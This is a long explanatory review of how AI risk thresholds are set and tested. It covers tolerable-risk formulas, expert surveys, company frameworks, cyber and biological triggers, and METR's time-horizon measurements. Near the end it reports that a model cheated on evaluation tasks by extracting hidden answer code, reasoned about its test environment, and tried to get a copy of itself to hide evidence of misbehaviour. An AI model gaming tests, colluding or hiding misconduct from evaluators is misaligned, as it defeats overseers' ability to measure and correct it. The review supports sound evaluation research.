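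This can lead a regulator to reject the design that would kill fewer people on average. Suppose one plant has a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000 of killing 10 people, and another has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million of killing 1,000. On average, the second would kill a fifth as many people as the first. But the first passes the Dutch test, while the second exceeds the test's limit tenfold. Both would pass under the proportional limit.

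There are reasons to accept that trade-off. An event that kills a thousand people at once can also overwhelm hospitals and make a region uninhabitable, and a count of deaths leaves out those effects. Koessler and colleagues think a larger margin of safety is prudent where harm is more serious and harder to reverse. This argument is strongest for existential risks.

The curve is hard to use for events as severe as some definitions of catastrophe require. For the 10 million deaths in Bostrom and Ćirković's definition, the Dutch formula sets a limit of one in 100 quadrillion a year, and even the proportional formula sets it at one in 100 billion. The Dutch regulator never meant its formula for such cases, and no method of estimating AI risk could show that a developer had met either limit.

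Smaller catastrophes might also exceed the limit. The fault tree for an AI-assisted attack gave an illustrative risk of 0.6 per cent a year. If that attack killed 60 people, the Dutch limit would be about 1 in 3.6 million, and the risk would be some 21,000 times the limit. The inputs to the tree were invented, so this result is not evidence about real models. But the risk would still exceed the limit if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, so a rough estimate can be good enough when the risk is very far from the limit.

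Regulators disagree about what probability of a deadly accident is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a review by Sandia National Laboratories in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for certain fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs with benefits. An AI regulator that copied a limit would have to choose among values that differ by a factor of 100,000.

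### The case for and against risk thresholds for AI

A risk threshold is defined by the harm itself rather than by a proxy such as a model's capabilities. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may accept 100 times as much risk from one as from the other without noticing. If it measured both in expected deaths, it could see the difference and spend its safety budget accordingly. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would provide this benefit. A threshold also commits the company to a limit before it has a finished model worth billions of dollars and a strong motive to find the model's risk acceptable.

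The same motive can distort the estimate. A company that can't change the limit can still choose optimistic assumptions, and few outsiders could prove it wrong. The paper suggests bringing in external assessors and having each estimate only one step of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen or releasing it, so that none of them would know which answer kept the total risk below the limit.

However, splitting the work between assessors could hide dependence between the steps. If five assessors each give their step a 20 per cent chance, the product is about 0.03 per cent. But if a group that managed the first step then had a 50 per cent chance at each of the other four, the true figure would be 1.25 per cent, about 40 times higher.

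Risk thresholds also leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, because the regulator prescribes only the result. But the regulator has to examine each company's estimate and may need to produce its own, which is hard when there have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on hostile groups, so neither has all the information needed for an estimate.

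Some people object to setting any risk threshold because AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem by limiting which consequences a person is responsible for. A regulator could likewise restrict the threshold to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other developer could be held accountable. People would still disagree about how to value a life or future generations, but a company that releases a model has already accepted some risk to both, even if it hasn't stated how much.

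An example shows how a risk threshold could help to set capability thresholds, as they advise. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an added risk of 0.05 per cent a year of an attack with more than 50 deaths, and that ten groups a year attempt one. Testers sort models into three levels of ability, which add 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance of success. Across ten groups, the added yearly risk is about 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent. The middle level exceeds the limit, so reaching it should trigger safeguards. If these stop nine attempts in ten, they cut the risk at the middle level to 0.01 per cent, which is within the limit. At the highest level they cut it only to 0.1 per cent, which is still twice the limit, so a model at that level would need stronger safeguards or should not be released.

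If there were really 100 such groups, even a model at the lowest level would exceed the limit. So the authors would let a risk estimate inform a release decision alongside other evidence, but not determine whether a company may release a model or where a capability threshold is set. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release.

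### What experts agreed on

Between August and October 2024, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked experts about many of these choices. The researchers invited 379 experts, mostly from a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 166 took part. These experts rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers also held a public consultation with 45 participants.

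The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They also wanted a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), with different limits for different kinds of harm (1.22). They thought reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking (1.23).

The experts only partly shared Koessler and colleagues' view of how risk thresholds should be used. They agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment (1.22), and averaged 0.00 on whether exceeding one should lead to a strict rule such as a ban. But they agreed much less strongly with using them to set capability thresholds (0.56), which Koessler and colleagues consider the main purpose. A similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, averaged 0.70 among experts outside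 the private sector and −0.08 among those within it.

Opinions varied most on whether some thresholds should use training compute. Experts from the private sector tended to oppose using compute to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the other experts tended to support it (0.79). The experts were also divided on whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause development, and whether models that anyone can download need separate thresholds. They mildly supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, other industries' limits or cost-benefit analysis, with no clear favourite.

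These averages describe only the people who answered, who were not a random sample of experts. Many skipped questions, and only about 115 answered the last ones. The survey also had no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so sceptics could express that view only in the comments. Jonas Schuett helped write both this survey and the paper by Koessler and colleagues. His involvement in both may have influenced the choice of statements, though not how people answered them.

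### What companies have written down

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could keep the promise by defining the thresholds in terms of capability, without giving a probability.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 per cent and xAI 13 per cent. The other nine scored below 10 per cent.

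None of the twelve companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI scored 10 per cent on this criterion because it quantified severe harm, but it didn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. Magic received the same score for a similar step, and Meta received it for hoping to encourage research into quantifying risks. xAI set the severity for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gave no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

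The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues compared the companies with an ideal drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They also judged only what the policies contained, so a company with a private risk limit would get no credit for it. They examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its policy. Still, whether a policy states a probability is easy to check and depends little on the scorers' judgement.

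### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total chance of a harm, whatever its causes. Marginal risk is the part that an AI system adds to a baseline. If terrorists have a 1 per cent chance each year of carrying out a large chemical attack, and a new model raises this to 1.2 per cent, the model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

For harms that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the marginal risk, which is the increase a model causes. A limit of 0.5 per cent on the total risk would forbid every model in this example, including one that made no difference or helped the police to prevent attacks. They want the increase stated in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. If AI creates a new risk, such as a system that escapes human control,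 the baseline is zero, so the marginal risk and the total risk are the same.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn that if the baseline moves, absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

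Suppose a rule allows each new model to raise the yearly risk by up to 0.25 percentage points above its level when the model is released. The risk starts at 1 per cent, and ten models in a row each add 0.2 points. All ten pass, and the risk triples to 3 per cent. If developers had to measure every increase from the original 1 per cent, the second model would fail because it would bring the total increase to 0.4 points. A rule that allowed each model to raise the current risk by 20 per cent would be even looser, as ten such increases would take the risk from 1 per cent to 6.2 per cent.

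Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models can hide the added risk completely. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models, either of which is enough to raise the yearly risk from 1 to 3 per cent. Each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, because the risk would stay at 3 per cent if it alone withdrew its model. But the risk would fall to 1 per cent if both companies withdrew theirs.

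Company policies have allowed for this kind of reasoning. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's that let the company consider competitors' practices. In the version they scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The increase may be small for each company, and lowering safeguards may even be reasonable for a careful developer that would otherwise lose its customers to a careless one. But if every company reasons this way, they will all lower their safeguards to match the least careful developer's.

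European transport regulation has a comparative rule that avoids the upward drift. A new system must introduce no more risk than the best existing ones, so each comparison can only maintain the standard or tighten it. AI developers could adopt a similar rule, or measure risk against a fixed year. However, a fixed baseline would become harder to estimate over time, because by 2035 nobody will be able to observe how many attacks there would have been without AI.

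Another solution is to cap the total risk from all models and divide the allowed risk among developers. No company could do this by itself, because its share would depend on how much risk its competitors were allowed to impose.

### Who should decide

Most of the people who could die in an AI catastrophe have no say in an AI company's decisions. The company receives much of the benefit of releasing a model, while people outside it bear most of the risk. One view is therefore that neither companies nor the safety organisations that advise them have the right to decide how large that risk may be. The same objection applies to the unelected group of Western and Chinese scientists who proposed "red lines" for AI systems in March 2024, including a ban on carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks by themselves, although the lines may be sensible.

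Most participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* seem to have shared at least part of this objection. They firmly rejected thresholds set only by companies (−1.43), even as a temporary arrangement until governments took over (−1.03). They mildly opposed leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

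The usual reply is that somebody else had to set a tolerance because no public body had. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, when regulators were only starting to discuss risk thresholds for AI. They thought regulators were the most legitimate people to define the thresholds, but wanted companies to start experimenting immediately. The American state laws that followed specify a severity but no probability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, but lets them choose the criteria.

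This reply justifies a temporary limit if the company publishes it and gives its reasons, but it doesn't justify choosing one without consulting anybody. Stelling and colleagues scored almost every company zero on whether it sought outside guidance on its risk tolerance. A secret or unstated tolerance is less democratic than a published one, because voters and legislators can't object to a number they haven't seen.

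Public decisions of this kind are possible even on technical subjects. The American nuclear regulator, for example, consulted the public on the safety goals it published in 1983. Some participants in the survey doubted that ordinary people knew enough about AI to contribute much, but such knowledge matters more for estimating a risk than for deciding whether to accept it. Engineers are better placed to judge whether a model adds 0.1 or 1 per cent a year to the chance of an attack, but they have no special authority to decide that 0.1 per cent is acceptable to the people who might be killed. Many of those people live in countries whose governments have no power over the company.

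## How is a threshold turned into something that can be tested?

Testers cannot directly measure whether an AI model stays within a risk threshold such as 0.05 per cent a year, because they can only observe whether the model completes a task. Somebody therefore has to work out which task, and how many successes, correspond to the threshold.

### From an outcome to a trigger

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to do this for cyberattacks in a way that every AI company could share. One of their scenarios shows the steps:

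1. **Scenario.** Analysts specify an attacker, a target and a method. Here, a criminal group takes over a large company's network and demands a ransom.
2. **Causal steps.** They divide the attack into stages that must all succeed, from entering the network to doing the damage.
3. **Probabilities.** They estimate each stage's chance of success, assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply. In this scenario, seven stages with chances of between 50 and 90 per cent give 8.4 per cent overall.
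4. **Expected harm.** They multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the average loss per success.
5. **Indicator.** They choose something measurable to stand in for a part of the estimate that AI could change, such as how often a model completes a simulated attack.
6. **Trigger value.** They choose the result at which a developer must act.

Ideally, the trigger value is the test result at which the estimated harm reaches the limit. If analysts choose the value another way, the test may still be useful, but passing it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

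### How companies word their capability thresholds

Most companies skip the middle steps and just describe a dangerous ability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds that companies had published. The table paraphrases five of them and adds Anthropic's later position, as Anterola and colleagues describe it.

| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can | Compared with |
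|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Let a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Published research and other tools |
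| Meta | Find and exploit flaws in well-protected popular software that would take expert teams a month or more | Human experts and black-market prices |
| Magic | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold | The attacker's cost without the model |
| Anthropic (policy of February 2026) | No cyber threshold | None |

A model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on an ability and Google DeepMind's on added harm. Testers must also decide what counts as "sufficient" help or a "reasonably" hardened target. Jackson and colleagues warn that such words let thresholds shift as models improve. They also found that policies often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, which can completely change a test's result. In its first framework, OpenAI suggested a number,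 a more than twofold gain in an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but later dropped it for unknown reasons.

The lower thresholds for biological weapons are more alike. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe significant help to people with limited training or resources who want to make a known weapon. But similar wording doesn't make a threshold testable. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as admitting in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the company's lower threshold. Anthropic also wrote that many existing models gave the "significant help" described in its upper threshold, if the phrase was read literally, and that it would probably revise the wording.

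### What makes a good tripwire

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) says that a tripwire's description should be specific enough to guide the design of a test, and that the ability it describes should be one that might appear fairly soon. His other three criteria are a plausible account of the harm, very high potential damage, and protections that may be hard to put in place. He includes threats with a real chance of costing more than $100 billion and those with a substantial chance of costing more than $10 billion. If a cheap fix exists, he thinks the developer should apply it without waiting for a tripwire.

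The damage criterion applies after society has had time to respond. Karnofsky's example is a model that is very good at fraud. Early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses became enormous. Fraud could therefore be a poor tripwire even if it is a serious problem.

To make tripwires testable, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within about a year. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but developers can design cheaper tests of the skills it requires. A model that fails one of these would probably fail the full task too. A model that passes the limit eval might still be unable to help a real attacker, but no practical test could show this, so Karnofsky thinks the developer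 should act as if the danger were real.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, focus more on where to set the threshold when the evidence is poor. They recommend a margin of safety, so that a developer acts when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes severe. For a model that anyone can download, the threshold might be halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw the model later. Developers should set some thresholds without counting on a model's safeguards, since users can often get round them or remove them by further training.

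They don't want every measurable increase to count as intolerable, because this would discourage developers from looking for small increases. A small increase should instead prompt more testing. They also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of a result's confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the data. If that range includes the threshold, the developer should collect more data before concluding that the model is below it.

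These recommendations are sensible, but they don't include a trigger value. Raman and colleagues set their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at a model that is "substantially more useful" than existing sources, but they define "substantial" only as more than detectable. A year later, in the paper on cyber thresholds, most of the same researchers criticised companies for using such vague qualifiers.

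### A formula for added harm

Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from each kind of attack, or "pathway", as:

Expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, then add up the differences:

Added harm = sum over all pathways of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

Finally, they multiply the result by a number for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1. A model that anyone can download counts as 2, because attackers can copy it, alter it and remove its safeguards. Access limited to vetted customers counts as 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the pathway, since a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate company more easily than a petty criminal can.

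The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divides this among ten pathways. For ransom attacks on large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at an average cost of $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. It then assumes that public access to a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 10 per cent more attempts, and that 60 per cent of the additional attempts would succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten pathways, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year.

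The authors repeatedly acknowledge that almost all of these inputs are their own priors, or initial judgements. The $500 billion comes from another group's study, whose 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to that $500 billion. They cite no source for the release multipliers.

Some of the choices greatly affect the estimate. The 60 per cent figure comes from Mythos Preview's results in a simulation, whereas multiplying the probabilities for each stage of the attack gave 8.4 per cent. The authors leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure for both pathways that rely on the simulation would cut their combined estimated harm from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

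Other choices make the total too low. The calculation counts only new attempts, so it leaves out any gain to existing attackers from using the model. If existing attackers used it too, and succeeded at the rate assumed for new attempts at the same crimes, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

### The lowest cyber trigger

Anterola and colleagues base their trigger on a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested successive models on it. Under the proposed rule, a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero. The model gets 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per attempt, and the testers must decide in advance which software to use and how many attempts to run.

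The token budget has to be part of the rule because models do better with more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes the task within the budget might therefore succeed for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens.

The paper gives an interval only for the result of 2 in 10. The other intervals in the table use the same method (exact Clopper–Pearson).

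| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, which shows how much small samples can vary. The success rates of the three models with no completions are listed as below 5 per cent, but so few runs can't establish that. Bringing the upper end of the confidence interval below 5 per cent would take 72 runs without a success.

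Both April models would have crossed the trigger. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cybersecurity and added safeguards under its own policy. Mythos Preview completed more attacks than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that required precautions, whether or not the company took any. A common trigger would have applied to both companies.

However, the trigger doesn't follow from the harm estimate. The paper estimates that a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, because it attributes most of the harm to simpler crimes such as phishing and assumes the model helps with those equally, whatever its result on the simulated attack. Two completions in ten attempts raise the total to $55.9 billion, and six raise it to $67.9 billion. If the limit were $1 billion, the trigger should have gone off well before the first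 completion.

According to the paper, its trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The paper sets the trigger at the first completions because these marked a clear change in ability, which OpenAI and the AI Security Institute had also considered important. It is therefore a minimum trigger, but nobody has shown what level of harm it corresponds to, and it was published three months after two models had crossed it. The paper also proposes higher triggers, for finding real software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help, and presents these as the more pressing policy question now.

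### Does the rule guard against a lucky run?

To stop the trigger from depending on "a single noisy draw", Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. This doesn't work. A model with a true success rate of zero can never succeed, so after even one success the exact lower bound must be above zero. For 1 success in 10 it is the rate r at which at least one success would have a 2.5 per cent chance:

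1 − (1 − r)^10 = 0.025, so r = 0.25%

One success in 1,000 runs would also meet the rule, with a lower bound of about 0.0025 per cent. The rule therefore requires only one success, and the interval doesn't make it any stricter.

Such a rule also penalises companies that test more carefully. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of setting off the trigger in 10 runs and a 63 per cent chance in 100. The authors want the number of runs fixed in advance, which would at least treat all companies equally, but they don't say what that number should be.

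Guarding against luck requires the lower bound to exceed some minimum rate above zero. With a minimum of 1 per cent, a model would need two successes in 10 runs, which give a lower bound of 2.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both still cross the trigger. With a minimum of 5 per cent, a model would need three successes, and GPT-5.5 would no longer cross it. The paper avoids such a minimum because someone would have to defend the number, but ignoring isolated successes requires a decision about how rare a success can be and still count.

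A stricter rule also misses more dangerous models, unless testers do more runs:

| Rule | Chance of triggering if the true rate is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 runs (the proposed rule) | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| At least 2 in 10 | 0.4% | 26% | 85% |
| At least 3 in 50 | 1.4% | 89% | Over 99% |

The third rule uses the same 1 per cent minimum as the second but is much better at detecting models that succeed a tenth of the time. If 50 runs cost too much, a developer could do 10 and run the other 40 only after a success, but the first 10 runs would miss about a third of such models.

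Acting on one success is also defensible, since extra safeguards may do little harm compared with a missed danger. But then the rule should state that one success is enough. Raman and colleagues advise looking at the upper end of the interval, which would go further by requiring developers to show that a model is safe enough. Getting 0 successes in 10 attempts wouldn't show that, because the true rate could be as high as 31 per cent.

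### Why exposure would have to fall to 1.5 per cent

The harm estimate can also be used to calculate how strongly a developer would have to restrict access. If public access adds $67.9 billion of harm a year and the limit is $1 billion, at most 1 / 67.9 of that harm, or about 1.5 per cent, is acceptable, so safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5 per cent of it. Blocking 98.5 per cent of users wouldn't be enough if the most dangerous ones got through.

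| Release | Added harm per year (central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Vetted access appears to pass easily only because the paper assumes multipliers small enough for it to pass. The paper treats the 1.5 per cent as a target for auditors to check, and doesn't claim that any real vetting system achieves it. The target also depends on the estimated total cost of cybercrime, and would be about 7.4 per cent at one end of that estimate's range and 0.74 per cent at the other.

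The finding that harm from unrestricted public access exceeds $1 billion is more robust, because the estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the finding to be wrong. Better defences could reduce the harm, but the estimate doesn't include any reduction from them. Even if AI-assisted defence stopped all the added phishing, fraud and other common attacks, the estimated harm would still be about $18 billion.

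But the $1 billion limit doesn't fit this total, because California's law applies it to a single incident, and the $67.9 billion is a year's losses from many separate attacks. The paper's inputs imply about 1.9 million additional successful phishing attacks costing $10,000 each. These add up to $19 billion, but no single attack comes close to the law's definition of a catastrophe. The underlying estimate of cybercrime costs also includes spending on defence, which isn't property damage. The paper acknowledges both mismatches and uses $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

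The same inputs give a very different result for single incidents. Only two pathways, attacks on critical infrastructure and attacks that compromise a whole country's systems, have an average loss above $1 billion. Public access would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds a year, or one every 380 years. It would also add an attack through a software supplier about every three years, at an average cost of $500 million, and a few of those might exceed $1 billion. The figures for the most advanced attacks are small by assumption, so they are not evidence that AI-assisted cyber catastrophes are rare. But we can infer little about the chance of a single event above the limit from a total 68 times the limit. Under Karnofsky's criteria, the common frauds that make up most of the total would also count for less, because defenders can adapt to them.

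### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties, but don't arrive at a trigger. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can measure the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm per success. Analysts have to ask experts how likely a hypothetical group would be to succeed at each stage, and can't use records of real attacks to correct bad estimates, as they can for cybercrime.

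There is also no suitable indicator. A suitable one would have to cover the whole process, be hard enough that the best models don't already get top marks, and have been validated by more than one company. The paper found no test that met all three conditions. Many existing tests measure knowledge, while much of the difficulty is in obtaining materials and mastering practical laboratory skills. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process, but they are small and outsiders can't repeat them.

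The paper argues that help with planning may make little difference while the practical stages remain difficult, and this is true of the absolute probability of success. If planning succeeds half the time and everything after it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, perfect planning raises the total only from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. But it also doubles the expected harm. If a success killed a million people, expected deaths would rise from 500 to 1,000 per attempt. A practical stage may also be easier to pass than the odds of any one method suggest. With three independent methods, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27 per cent.

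Instead of a trigger, the paper describes what one would need. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates many times to reflect the uncertainty. The trigger might go off if at least a tenth of these simulations showed the model doubling the overall chance of success, provided that the gain came from the difficult practical stages. No suitable set of expert estimates exists yet. The proposed trigger also concerns mass-casualty attacks, so it could miss one that killed 60 people and counted as a catastrophe under California's law. (For AI systems that speed up AI research, the authors use a different kind of threshold, based on the rate of progress.)

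### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues object to triggers that treat a model as dangerous above a certain score and safe below it. They propose using Bayesian networks, which estimate a probability of harm and revise it as evidence arrives. A network consists of variables, such as a model's skill at writing deceptive emails or the quality of a company's defences, joined by arrows that show which variables influence which. Analysts specify the probability of each variable's possible states, given the states of the variables that influence it.

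Suppose analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model can give expert-level help. If it can, they put the yearly risk of a certain attack at 2 per cent, and if it can't, at 0.5 per cent. The overall risk is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.65 per cent. The model then passes a test that 80 per cent of capable models would pass, but only 20 per cent of others. The chance that it is capable becomes:

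(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

The estimated risk rises to about 0.96 per cent. A later incident or a second test would change the estimate again. With a simple trigger, the developer would know only that the model had passed.

A network can also represent dependence between the steps of an attack, whereas multiplying their probabilities assumes the steps are independent. Analysts can use it to find which ability or defence affects the risk most. But somebody still has to choose the level of risk at which a developer must act. If the limit were 0.8 per cent, this one test result would push the estimated risk over it. The main difference from a cut-off on a test score is that this limit applies to the risk estimated from all the evidence combined.

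This flexibility requires many more estimates. A two-state variable that depends on ten other two-state variables can need 1,024 probabilities. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues list this growth and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the method's main limits. The cyber paper illustrates the approach with phishing but doesn't set a threshold. Jackson and colleagues expect the first networks to be fairly small and to cover only a few of the most critical thresholds. They favour starting with cyber risk because it has better records than other areas, though records of AI-enabled attacks are still scarce. A network for biological weapons could show the uncertainty more clearly, but it would need the expert estimates that are missing now.

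## Can tests show how close AI is to a threshold?

To predict when AI will reach a dangerous threshold, testers need a scale that still works as scores rise, a fixed procedure, and a known relation between the score and the harm. In 2026, they had trouble with all three.

### A scale that runs out

The best-known trend line in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and shows each model's "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long human experts take to do each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent. If a model completes nearly all the one-hour tasks, half the four-hour tasks and few of the day-long ones, its horizon is about four hours.

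This works only if the best models still fail some of the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that took people eight hours or more. By May, leading models could complete all but a few of the tasks, as Anterola and colleagues noted. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

Cheating made the scale even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores cheating attempts. The last column shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, if horizons doubled every four months.

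| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 15 months |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 5 months |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already reached |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three values robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That judgement is sensible for one model, but it relies on the trend having continued, so it can't show whether progress has sped up.

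Smaller errors matter less, because the horizon grows exponentially. In March 2026 METR estimated that correcting for uncertainty in the human completion times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, and couldn't rule out 60 per cent. With a doubling time of four months, models would reach a given horizon only about two months later with the 30 per cent correction, and about five months later with the 60 per cent one.

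On 20 November, METR released a new version with longer, more open-ended tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. But these gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

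Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is good evidence against reading the chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an office, but weaker evidence that progress has slowed, because employees may give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the measured horizon.

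A software horizon is even less informative about other kinds of work. In January METR noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. Measuring how close a model is to helping with a biological weapon therefore requires a different test.

### Test conditions and models that recognise a test

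A score also depends on how testers obtain it. On the simulated network attack, for example, a larger token budget raised performance considerably. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If a developer changes the budget, the prompts and the model at the same time, nobody can tell from the score how much the model itself has improved.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

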